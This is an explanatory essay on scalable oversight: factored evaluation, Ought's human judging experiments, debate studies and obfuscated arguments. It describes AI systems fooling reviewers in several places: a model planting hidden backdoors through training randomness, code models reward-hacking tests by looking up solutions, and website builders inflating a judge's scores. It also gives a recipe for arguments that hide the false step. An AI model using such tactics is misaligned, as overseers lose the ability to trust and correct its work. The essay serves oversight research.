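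Claims that no flaw exists differ from the claims that define NP. A person can show that a program has a flaw by pointing to it, but there may be nothing to point to that shows the program has none. Computer scientists have a separate class, co-NP, for problems where a "no" answer can be proved quickly. One commenter on Wentworth's post put the question of whether a plan is free of a hidden dangerous message in this class. Seeing the plan doesn't settle the question, even if the plan is harmless.

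"This is the best plan" is a claim of the same kind, because it means that no better plan exists. A salesman can easily check that a route costs less than $500, but to confirm that it is the cheapest, he has to rule out every other route. In Knuth's problem, a computer can easily check a proposed solution for *m* = 16 by following three trips through 4,096 points. Showing that solutions exist for every larger *m* takes a proof, because no number of such checks can establish it.

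Sometimes a short proof can show that no better plan exists. *Variation in Verification* (2025) gives the example of convex optimization, a family of problems that includes simple cases of allocating limited resources. Suppose a baker has 40 kilos of flour and 60 hours of oven time. A batch of cakes needs one kilo and two hours, and earns $5. A batch of loaves needs one kilo and one hour, and earns $4. Twenty batches of each use up all the flour and oven time and earn $180.

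We can prove that no plan earns more by valuing flour at $3 a kilo and oven time at $1 an hour. At these prices, a batch of cakes uses $5 worth of resources and a batch of loaves uses $4 worth, exactly what they earn. All the baker's resources are worth $120 + $60 = $180, so no plan can earn more than that. Anyone can check this without considering other plans. Mathematicians call the two prices a dual certificate. Nobody knows of anything similar for most open questions, such as which climate policy is best.

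Factored evaluation avoids part of this problem, because the judge only has to compare the two plans the experts propose. But to trust the winner, the judge has to assume that an opponent who could have found a better plan would have proposed it.

### Answers optimized to pass

A flaw is harder to find if someone has tried to hide it, and dividing the checking can help a cheat who knows how the judges have divided it. In a Sudoku grid, an accidental wrong digit causes a repetition in three groups: its row, its column and its box. A cheat can instead take a correct grid and swap two digits in the same row of the same box, which causes repetitions in only two columns. If each worker overlooks a repetition 10% of the time, the swap escapes one time in a hundred, compared with one in a thousand for the accidental error. In the contract, a dishonest drafter would spread the conflict over three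 clauses if the workers could see only two at a time.

Selecting answers that pass a check makes the check less reliable, even if the model has no intention to deceive. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model gives the right answer one time in ten, about 92% of the answers that pass are right. If the question is so hard that the model is right only one time in a thousand, about 9% are. The judge's error rate is the same in both cases, but the harder question produces far more wrong answers for each right one. Training then makes the problem worse by teaching the model to produce more of whatever passed.

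A commenter on *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*, a discussion of an earlier proposal by Leike, objected to having AI systems do research on AI safety. The commenter argued that optimizing for research that looks promising to a human reviewer also encourages whatever fools the reviewer, so evaluation is not actually easier. A reply said it was very unclear how serious this problem would be for such research.

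Leike concedes that adversarial answers may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, though he thinks they might still be easier to evaluate than to produce. In one of his examples, a malicious system plants a hidden weakness in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would approve the training code. He also writes that when code is too dangerous to run before someone has reviewed it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

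Part of the disagreement is about how common such cases are. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth attributes to Paul Christiano, who developed iterated amplification, the view that solutions are generally easy to verify, and he traces much of their disagreement to it. Wentworth writes that if solutions are easy to verify, delegation is viable in some deep and general sense. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* (2025) goes task by task instead, noting that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others. For a particular kind of question, knowing what a flaw would look like and who could find it seems more useful than a general principle about whether evaluation is easy.

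### One path instead of the whole tree

The argument about large trees is easier to put into numbers. Suppose every question splits into four subquestions, and it takes six levels below the root to reach questions that a worker can answer directly. The number of questions in the tree is

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,461.

A path from the root to a single leaf has only seven questions. If each question takes ten minutes, the whole tree takes 910 hours and the path takes 70 minutes.

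The path also works with less reliable workers. If everyone in the tree has to be right, an even chance of success requires each worker to make no more than about one mistake in 7,900 questions. On the path, one mistake in 11 questions is good enough.

These figures leave out the experts' work. Six questions on the path split into four subquestions each, and both experts have to answer all 24. The honest expert has to know all the answers and be ready to answer along any other path. If the only way to learn the answers is to work through the tree, the expert does the 910 hours of work instead of the judges. That is still useful when the expert is a fast model and the judges are people, but it doesn't make the question easier to answer.

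Ought arrived at the single path while working on problems with factored generation. If oracles answered most of the subquestions, workers would have to expand only the most difficult parts of the tree, but someone had to choose those parts. Ought suggested leaving the choice to adversaries, who would win if they found a case where dividing the question didn't work. The resulting process is very close to factored evaluation, because an expert supplies an answer, an opponent disputes it, and workers with limited context examine the disputed part.

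The argument is convincing as an account of experiments. Experimenters testing whether a question can be divided can skip the easy parts, and an adversary is good at finding the hard ones. But the argument relies on oracles who already know the answers. If nobody knows the answer, no oracle can stand in for a branch, and workers still have to go through the entire tree to produce it. Ought had shown that *testing* factored generation efficiently looks like evaluation, but not quite that evaluation can replace factored generation.

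Rohin Shah makes a more modest claim in his Alignment Newsletter summary, that factored evaluation lends itself better to time-saving tricks such as following a single branch, as debate does. But when judges could ask about whatever they liked, Ought's evaluation trees also became very large. One ran for more than two months, with 195 assignments for 22 participants, and ended without a verdict. Ought then introduced a rule called Most Interesting Branch, under which the two experts agree on one path to explore and don't contest the rest.

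This saving depends on someone identifying the right branch. Suppose the wrong answer rests on an error in a single leaf. A judge who chooses branches at random has a 1 in 4,096 chance of reaching that leaf. An expert who picks the right branch 90% of the time at each level will reach it about 53% of the time. If the expert can only narrow the choice to two of the four branches each time, and the judges follow both, they have to answer 127 questions instead of seven. If the expert has no idea where the error is, the judges have to answer all 5,461.

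The judge also has to recognize the error once somebody points to it. Leike relies on this in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He says people are not good at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if a second model points to a possible bug, it is much easier to tell whether it is one.

Commenters on Wentworth's post argued about this. One had looked at entries from a competition for programs with a concealed malicious function, and found that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once somebody explained it. This commenter asked for examples of attacks that remain hard to recognize. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. He also took the unreliability of juries as a sign that a lawyer can point out a flaw in the other side's case without jurors being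 able to verify it.

Another participant doubted this because jurors may misunderstand the legal standard or decide to ignore it. The first commenter answered that the extreme case isn't the only one that matters. One can look for errors that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and see whether they become common as the work gets harder. In software, one can also settle whether a flaw is real by carrying out the attack. Experiments on factored evaluation can measure the same thing by giving judges a fixed amount of time and seeing how often they accept a valid objection.

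Another commenter saw a gap in this approach. Suppose a model keeps pointing out problems and people fix each one. Confirming each problem is easy, but when the model stops finding any, people still have to decide whether to believe that none are left. A judge who follows one branch is in the same position. If the honest expert loses the dispute about that branch, the judge learns little about the others. The verdict depends on how well the expert searches for errors, and sometimes an honest expert can't find the faulty step.

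### Evaluation as a source of rewards

Developments since 2019 have supported the last of Ought's reasons, that training a model requires evaluations as well as demonstrations. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He says training works best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, and the result closely tracks quality and can rank solutions instead of just passing or failing them.

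Human judges who take 70 minutes to settle one dispute fall far short of this. Models would have to do most of the judging, or a reward model would have to learn from a small sample of human verdicts.

A reward also has to stay accurate while a model is learning to maximize it. For code, the usual reward is whether a program passes tests. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) cites studies that found such tests accepting wrong solutions or rejecting right ones, and others that found a gap between passing the tests and doing what the user wanted. The Qwen Team looked for such problems in training data for one of its models. About 60% of all the model's attempts passed the tests, compared with about 72% of those in which it had retrieved existing solution material, so the tests were rewarding the model for looking up the answer.

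The team then added a judge that filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests, and a monitor that watched how the model arrived at its solutions. Across three sets of programming tasks, the share the model solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team still doubts that any fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, and argues that developers have to keep improving the verifier along with the model.

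*The Verification Horizon* also describes a reward for websites in which a model scores aspects such as function, appearance and layout separately. When this judge saw only the source code, the models building the sites could raise their scores by writing more code. A judge that opened the site in a browser and clicked through it was harder to fool. Splitting the evaluation into aspects was not enough by itself, because the judge also needed to see what the code did.

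## Human experiments that divided evaluation

The arguments for dividing evaluation depend on people being able to judge correctly from only a small part of the evidence. Ought tested this with human judges in 2019 and 2020 and got mixed results. Other researchers have since run many debates with human judges, often with more success, but their judges read the entire debate.

### The music-review game

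In Ought's 2019 game, the root question was what a reviewer for Pitchfork, a music magazine, thought of an album. Two experts read the whole review and proposed different answers. One was honest, and the other tried to make the judge accept a plausible wrong answer. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question went to a different judge, as in the procedure *evaluate*.

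The experts could not lie about a quotation's wording or its position in the review, but a genuine quotation can still mislead. For example, a judge might ask whether the reviewer likes the singing, and the malicious expert might quote "a voice that never quite commits". The honest expert can then quote the sentence before it, which shows that the reviewer was describing the band's previous album. This works if the context fits into a short quotation and the honest expert thinks to look for it.

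Ought expected participants to discover good ways of questioning the experts just by trying to win. They did find some interesting tactics, but many were useful only for Pitchfork reviews or under the game's rules. For example, asking for the last sentence of a review might win games about albums, but it wouldn't help with a question like which climate policy to choose.

Some participants proposed more general strategies. One was to split each expert's answer into separate claims, then ask both experts for evidence on each claim and for arguments about whose evidence was better. Another was to ask both experts how likely each answer was to be the better one and which parts of the answers were likely to mislead. Ought thought that no strategy was sufficient alone. It concluded that a few people with some background in probability and logic would have to work on the problem full-time.

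So dividing an evaluation was hard for the same reason as dividing an SAT question, because somebody has to find a useful split. A judge with two finished answers can see what the dispute is about, but still has to work out which six questions would settle it.

Even well-trained participants sometimes misread a question or a text, and one such mistake could let the malicious expert win. Suppose three judges work on successive levels of a tree, each chooses correctly 90% of the time, and a single wrong choice is enough to lose. The honest expert then wins about 73% of the time. If three people vote at each level and their errors are independent, this rises to about 92%, but the judging takes three times as much work. Ought began to test this kind of ensembling to keep the malicious expert from winning through avoidable mistakes.

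The trees were already too large without the extra votes. If every judge asks all six questions, two levels contain 6 + 36 = 42 subquestions, and a third would add 216. The tree that ran for more than two months without a verdict had 42. An unfinished tree provides no evidence on whether the strategy would have led the judge to the honest answer.

The Most Interesting Branch rule let a game finish after following a single path. But the experts chose the path, so the test depended partly on their choice. If they choose a path on which the malicious expert's error is easy to expose, the judges' success is little evidence of how they would do on the other paths. Ought needed the malicious expert to look for the path that was hardest to judge, which takes as much skill as asking good questions.

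In October 2019, Ought wrote that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably for these reading questions. It did not report how often the honest expert won. It decided that its own staff would devise the strategies from then on and participants would test them in small stages, starting with one-layer trees.

### Judging one step at a time

Ought published the results of a more controlled experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, in January 2020. An expert wrote the whole argument in advance, so judges did not have to invent subquestions as they did in the music-review game. Each judge only had to say whether a single step was convincing.

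The experts were Ought employees. One read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a root claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations," choosing a claim whose truth or falsehood was at least 90% certain. The same expert then built a claim tree to support the root claim, whether it was true or false. A second expert read the review and chose quotations that might undermine each step.

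Every tree came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, subclaims supported the root claim, and quotations supported the subclaims. Some judges at depth 2 saw one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals. Others saw the root claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true.

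Ought collected 2,722 judgments and analyzed 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. The trees averaged 4.2 steps at depth 2, and on average seven or eight people judged each step.

Ought combined people's judgments of each step by taking a percentile. If four people think a step is 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% likely to be valid, the 50th percentile is 25% and the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A step passed if the chosen percentile was above a threshold. Ought uses the term "weakest-link" semantics for the requirement that every step pass.

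It measured the results in three ways. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, recall is the share of true claims that are accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims classified correctly. Ought cared most about precision, because accepting a false claim seemed worse than rejecting a true one. For each depth, it looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall with a precision above 80%:

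| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps per tree | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 include two claims that Ought left out at depth 2.)

For comparison, rejecting every claim would give an accuracy of 0.51. Judges who saw only the root claims could not tell which were true. Their median credence was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they were right about 20 of the 51 claims. The arguments therefore gave some useful information to the judges who saw them.

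It is hard to say how much, because Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the judgments. If it had fixed them beforehand, a split at least as favorable as 10 true claims and one false one would occur by chance less than once in 500 times. But trying many settings and keeping the best will usually produce one that looks good. Even at depth 0, where the judges were only guessing, this search found a setting with perfect precision, which accepted just two claims.

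The best setting at depth 2 was an unusual combination of the 1st percentile, which is close to the lowest of seven or eight judgments, and a threshold of 23%. One judge who strongly doubted one step could therefore lead to the entire tree being rejected. Raising the threshold to 29% lowered accuracy to 0.67. Accuracy was 0.59 with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and 0.55 with the 50th percentile and a threshold of 75%.

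The results were so sensitive because judges often disagreed widely about the same step. One pattern in the raw judgments is easier to trust, although it also depends on a choice of percentile. Ought took the 25th percentile of the judgments for each step and found that nine trees for false claims had a step where this value was below 25%, compared with only one tree for a true claim. So in some arguments for false claims, roughly a quarter or more of the judges of a particular step thought it unlikely to be valid, even without seeing the rest of the argument.

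### Whether the second level helped

At depth 1, a single step connects the quotations to the root claim. Each judge sees the whole step, so the judging isn't divided, even though the judges have limited context. Only the depth-2 trees split an argument into several steps that different people judge. The comparison between depth 1 and depth 2 is therefore the experiment's best evidence on dividing an evaluation.

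By that comparison, dividing the argument made almost no difference. At depth 2, judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than at depth 1, and Ought states that its results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly. The difference was small even though judges who checked the root claim at depth 2 had more to read. They could also read up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 characters of rebuttals, while judges at depth 1 had 200 characters of each side's quotations.

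This may only mean that the claims were too simple. The experts had to choose claims that a small tree could support, so the claims stayed close to the text, and a few good quotations may have been enough. If a claim needs evidence from a whole book, one judge can't see all the relevant quotations at once, and the second level might matter much more. Ought hoped to move on to trees of depth 5 and claims about entire collections of books.

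Ought also lists several problems with the method. The people who wrote the claims understood the purpose of the experiment and may have unintentionally favored one kind of result. Many participants judged more than one step of the same tree, so they could have learned more of the argument than they were supposed to. Ought tried to avoid this when assigning the work and excluded people who reported it. It also changed the instructions slightly while collecting judgments.

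### False claims that passed

To study the errors, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It found nine false claims that passed (false positives) and 12 true claims that failed (false negatives).

In eight of the nine false positives, the judges overlooked that some part of the claim had no evidence. One root claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese communism and its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. Together these sound convincing, but none of them covers being glad about the political statement in particular. The reviewer was excited about the spread of the film's artistic treatment of history.

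The second expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review, and a quotation cannot show that evidence is missing. A written rebuttal such as "none of these subclaims is about the political statement" would probably have helped the judges, and Ought proposed allowing such rebuttals.

In other cases the contrary evidence existed but was too spread out to quote. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers or immature adults. The reviewer meant adults, and the review makes this clear in several places, for example by mentioning that one of them is a college graduate. But the second expert had only 200 characters to show it, while a full review can have about 5,000.

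Ought also found that eight of the nine trees had steps that were too complex. Judges had to weigh fine points of wording or decide how a quotation related to its rebuttal. Simpler steps would require a larger tree, and each additional step is another chance for a true claim to fail.

### True claims that failed

Mistakes by the experts contributed to eight of the 12 false negatives. For example, some experts wrote ambiguous claims or used subclaims more specific than the evidence justified. More practice and a second reader could prevent many of these mistakes.

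In six trees, however, the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect for a small tree. A review can show that a film is avant-garde by describing its scenes for two paragraphs without using the word. A paragraph in one review describes how a woman named Ruth puts up with an old racist at work, a driver whose truck blows smoke, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The whole paragraph leaves a positive impression of the film, but a judge who reads only one or two of its sentences has little reason to accept that the reviewer liked it.

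The book summaries by Wu and colleagues similarly lost information when the signs of a gradual change were too small in any one chapter to mention. Ought thought a larger tree could help, since its subclaims could explain how the details fit together, but someone would have to judge whether those explanations were accurate.

### The cost of requiring every step to pass

The weakest-link rule rejects some true claims even when the experts have argued for them well. Suppose judges accept each valid step 90% of the time, independently of the others. A tree with 4.2 steps, the average in Ought's experiment, then passes with probability

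0.9<sup>4.2</sup> ≈ 0.64,

so the rule rejects more than a third of true claims. By the same calculation, the recall of 42% that Ought measured would mean that a valid step passed about 81% of the time.

Deeper trees make this much worse. Ought's depth-2 trees had one step at the root and about 3.2 subclaims below it. If trees kept branching at that rate, a depth-5 tree would have about 152 steps. A true claim would then almost never pass if judges accepted each valid step 90% of the time. To keep the overall chance at 64%, they would have to accept each valid step about 99.7% of the time.

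A majority vote among seven judges would reach this level if each were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent. But the vote won't help much if the same quotations mislead most of them.

The rule's precision is also partly accidental. Suppose an argument for a false claim has one invalid step, which the judges catch 60% of the time. If all the valid steps passed, the claim would be accepted 40% of the time. But if each of the 3.2 valid steps wrongly fails 10% of the time, the claim is accepted only about 29% of the time. The additional rejections come from errors on valid steps, and the same errors cause the judges to reject true claims.

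The rule best suits a chain of reasoning in which every link is necessary, as in a proof. Evidence about a film is often different. If a reviewer gives a film one star, calls the acting wooden and finds the plot predictable, any two of these are enough to show that the reviewer disliked it. Yet under the rule, the whole claim fails if judges doubt the subclaim about the acting. Taking an average would solve this problem, but several good subclaims could then hide an invalid step that the argument depends on. Choosing the right rule requires knowing how the parts of the argument depend on one another.

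Alternatively, an opponent could dispute one step, as in the receipts example, and the judge could ignore the rest. A true claim then depends on only one judgment, so it would pass 90% of the time if the opponent picked a step at random. But a malicious opponent who knows which valid step will look doubtful to the judge will dispute that step. The claim would then pass only if all its steps looked convincing, which brings back most of the disadvantage of the weakest-link rule.

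### Debates over stories

In most experiments on debate, one judge reads everything the debaters write. The first large experiments with human judges gave discouraging results. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Professional writers argued for a right or a wrong answer to a question about a story and supported their arguments with quotations. The judges, 194 online workers, then had 90 seconds to choose between two answers.

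Some judges could see only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw both the quotations and the arguments. Quotations made the judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further. The writers worked independently, so no argument responded to the other side's.

A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a rebuttal for each side and gave judges up to five minutes. After the second round, judges who saw the arguments were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7%, and otherwise abstained. Judges who saw only the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gave no sign that arguments helped.

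The results improved when judges could not read the story at all. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hired members of New York University's debate team to argue about stories from the same collection. The judge could question the debaters for as many rounds as necessary, but each round slightly lowered the judge's score. A debater who lied had to defend the lie against an opponent who had read the same text.

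Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, compared with four for consultancies.

The debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average, or roughly 1,000 of its 27,700 characters. This is good evidence that a judge who sees very little of a text can reach the right verdict if both sides choose what to quote. It supports one assumption of factored evaluation, that experts can reduce a large body of material to a small amount of relevant evidence.

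But the judge also read all the arguments, about 1,000 words in an average session, much more than Ought's limit of 650 characters. The same judge followed the entire exchange, so a judge who doubted a quotation could ask about it in the next round and compare the reply with what the debater had said before. Ought's judges had to pass such doubts on to someone who had not seen the earlier replies, or could not raise them with the experts at all.

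Dividing the judgment is therefore only one of several possible explanations for the 15-point difference between Michael and colleagues' 84% accuracy and Ought's best accuracy of 69%. Michael and colleagues' judges chose between two answers, while Ought's assessed one claim at a time. Michael and colleagues' debaters also had more experience of arguing, and their opponents could write explanations instead of only quoting.

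### Mistakes that dividing the judgment might prevent

Michael and colleagues classified the roughly two dozen mistaken verdicts in their human debates by cause, allowing more than one cause per verdict. The judge overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of these verdicts and misunderstood the question in 17%. Dividing the work could help, because a judge who assesses only one short step might be less likely to miss something in it.

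In 46% of mistaken verdicts, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. Dividing the judgment can't recover evidence that neither debater presents. In another 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before the debaters could answer each other's claims. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round, which would address this without dividing the judgment.

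In 21%, the debaters did not respond to each other properly. Dividing the exchange might make this worse, because a judge who sees only one statement may not know that it fails to answer an earlier one. Each part would have to include the objection, the reply, and enough of the original claim for the judge to tell whether they are about the same thing.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The science fiction stories were useful because judges could hardly guess the answers. In 91% of debates, they started with 45% to 55% confidence in each side. On many other subjects, people already have beliefs that affect how they read the evidence.

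In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had AI debaters argue about factual claims on COVID-19. The judges were 34 people who accepted the mainstream scientific view and 34 who were skeptical of it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy changed little, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges but, for skeptical judges, 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

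A consultant who is wrong half the time may be too weak a baseline, because people who use a real AI system usually know that it is right more often than not and could just accept its answers. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the system answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Some participants read its arguments for both answers before they talked to it, and others talked to it straight away. Reading the arguments helped when the system was wrong, but gave no advantage overall.

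In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, checking the system's answers with online research made participants more confident in the answers, even wrong ones. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that researchers should evaluate a method by whether it gives an AI system an incentive to behave well, rather than by the usual measure of how much it improves the judge's accuracy over consultancy.

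Dividing the judgment might reduce the effect of prior opinions. A skeptical judge who reads a debate about whether masks prevent infection knows which conclusion each argument supports. Someone who only has to decide whether a quotation accurately reports a trial's result may not know which side it helps, and so has less reason to favor one. However, Ought's judges tended to believe the claims they saw even though they had no strong opinions about the films, and hiding the conclusion would not remove that bias.

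The most recent large study is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), with 507 human participants and Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater on both sides. The topics were little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that such aircraft had never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and did not improve after a consultancy.

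This shows that a debate can correct people who start out wrong, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from, and the judges had no source to rely on. The questions were also quite simple, since they required specialist knowledge but not several steps of reasoning. Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not ask specialists to verify them.

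### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested what Ought had called ensembling, with judges who had read the whole debate. When groups voted and gave more weight to confident members, their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Most of this improvement came from the debate, since individual judges in the pooled data reached 61.3% after reading it and voting added about four points.

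Discussing the debate in groups of two to four did not improve judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% afterwards. This gives some support to Ought's practice of combining independent judgments, which also fits better with keeping each worker's context small.

The judges' confidence was more useful. Judges who said after the debate that they were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the sample. A tree could send steps judged with less confidence than that to more judges. Ought's judges also gave a probability for each step, but Ought's results do not show whether the more confident judges were more accurate.

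### What remained untested

A direct test of dividing the judgment would give the same debates to two groups of judges. Judges in the first group would read each complete debate. Those in the second would each read a single exchange, and the experimenters would combine their verdicts using a rule fixed before they saw the results. Both groups would have to get the same total time. None of these studies ran such a test. Michael and colleagues recommend that judges base their decisions on the entire transcript.

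Some debates on physics problems did have an explicit tree structure, but they had a different difficulty, which was that the honest side could not find the error. Michael and colleagues did not find this a significant problem in their debates about stories, where a debater could usually point to a passage.

Ought did not publish a larger version of its claim-tree experiment. The researcher Wei Dai later commented on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), a post announcing the results, that he did not find the experiments very conclusive. He asked whether this had been the last update, what had happened to the planned experiments, and what that implied for the whole approach, but nobody replied there.

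Ought had moved on to forecasting tools and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant. In *Ought's theory of change*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) describe Ought as an applied machine learning lab and explain why they consider Elicit important. Stuhlmüller called Elicit "our bet on the compositional approach", meaning that Ought would test whether large tasks, such as answering a scientific question from the literature, could be broken into subtasks that people understand. The subtasks begin with brainstorming, so with Elicit, Ought went back to dividing the production of answers, but now language models did the work.

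## Long arguments whose errors no one can locate

In Michael and colleagues' debates about stories, an honest debater could usually answer a lie by quoting a passage. A physics question has no passage to quote, and the judge may not understand the concepts that decide it. Researchers at OpenAI held debates on such questions in 2019 and 2020. After fixing several weaknesses in the rules, they found one they could not fix. A debater could make a long argument for a wrong answer, and neither side could find the mistake in it.

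### Physics questions for non-physicists

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe the work from the second half of 2019. Two debaters who understood a question argued for different answers, one of them honestly, and a judge who was not an expert tried to pick the right one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful understanding but little mathematics. For example, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it is floating in water. Does the water level rise, fall or stay the same when the ice melts? (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water.)

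The team had also tried questions about texts, with judges who saw only short quotations, as in Ought's experiments. It settled on physics partly because the judge has to deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts, which makes physics a better imitation of work that is too expert to check. The team avoided questions whose answers nobody could explain. Videos settled one question about how slinkies behave, but the debaters could not explain the behavior convincingly, so there was no argument to examine.

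The team first planned to show many debates to online workers and look for a statistical improvement over simpler methods. The workers rushed, but the debates did not work reliably with smart, motivated judges either, even when they could question the debaters and spent about an hour. The team then decided that honesty should have an advantage large enough to see without statistics. The target was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate.

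### Evasion and ambiguity

In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing whatever they liked. A malicious debater could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it, or reply with a new one. One debater, when asked whether an answer would still hold if the density of an iceberg varied, asked what "varying" meant and changed the subject. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, and the debaters often just repeated their most persuasive points.

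The team therefore divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters, and then objected to each other's claims. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the topic of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. To make the test harder, the team let the malicious debater choose which objection to pursue. Both sides wrote their arguments at the same time. Otherwise, a malicious debater who controlled the framework could divide the problem misleadingly, with claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer.

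Shorter claims were also more ambiguous. One malicious debater argued that when the air escapes from a hollow iceberg, its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. "Displacement" can mean the water pushed aside by the ice alone, or by the ice and the trapped air together. Only the first increases, and only an increase in the second would make the water spill. Whichever step the honest debater challenged, the malicious debater could switch to the meaning that made that step true. The honest debater often couldn't make the switch clear in 250 characters to a judge who didn't know the subject.

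To prevent this, the team introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know which step is now in dispute, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the malicious debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, namely 2, 3, 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the argument counts 5 twice. If it doesn't, the only prime in that range is 7. The honest debater asks a copy whether "between" includes 5, then points out the error that follows from its answer. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

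Cross-examination takes place outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the replies that a debater quotes. Like the fingerprints in Kong and colleagues' method for outsourced computation, it commits each side to the details of its argument before anyone knows which details will matter. Because a person can't easily be copied the way a language model can, the team proposed that human debaters question a teammate who had left the room and knew only the earlier rounds. It also suggested going back and replaying the debate whenever an answer came as a surprise, though this relied on good faith.

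### A wrong argument with no visible error

These repairs depend on the honest debater knowing which step to attack. In one test, Beth Barnes, a member of the team, played both sides of a question about two pipes that squirt water. She was confident that without friction, both jets must reach equally far, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet reaches farther. She was fairly sure this second argument was wrong but couldn't locate the error. Under the rules, an argument stood if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

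A judge might well have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing. However, the rounds were meant to let judges decide one small claim instead of weighing two whole arguments in a field they didn't understand.

In 2020, the team found that debaters could deliberately construct such arguments, apparently for every physics question it was using. The team called them obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither can find the faulty step. An honest expert who knew the total of the receipts only from a bank statement would have the same trouble finding false subtotals.

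Formal logic provides a recipe. To defend a false statement F, the malicious debater picks a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false as far as either side knows, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. Either way, exactly one claim is false, and the honest debater has an even chance of attacking it. The malicious debater can split both claims again in a similar way that still leaves exactly one false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and any one is very probably true. In a physics debate, A would be a plausible statement about a force or a pressure, so that each step also looks relevant.

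The team illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Suppose the debate is over whether it has any prime factors apart from itself. The honest debater runs a fast test showing that it is not prime, and proves that the test is reliable. The malicious debater claims that there is no factor below some number X, and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. The smaller factor must be in one of these ranges, but if the malicious debater chooses X well, nobody can say which is more likely. An honest debater who could always identify the false claim would soon narrow the range down to the factor, which would break a widely used form of encryption.

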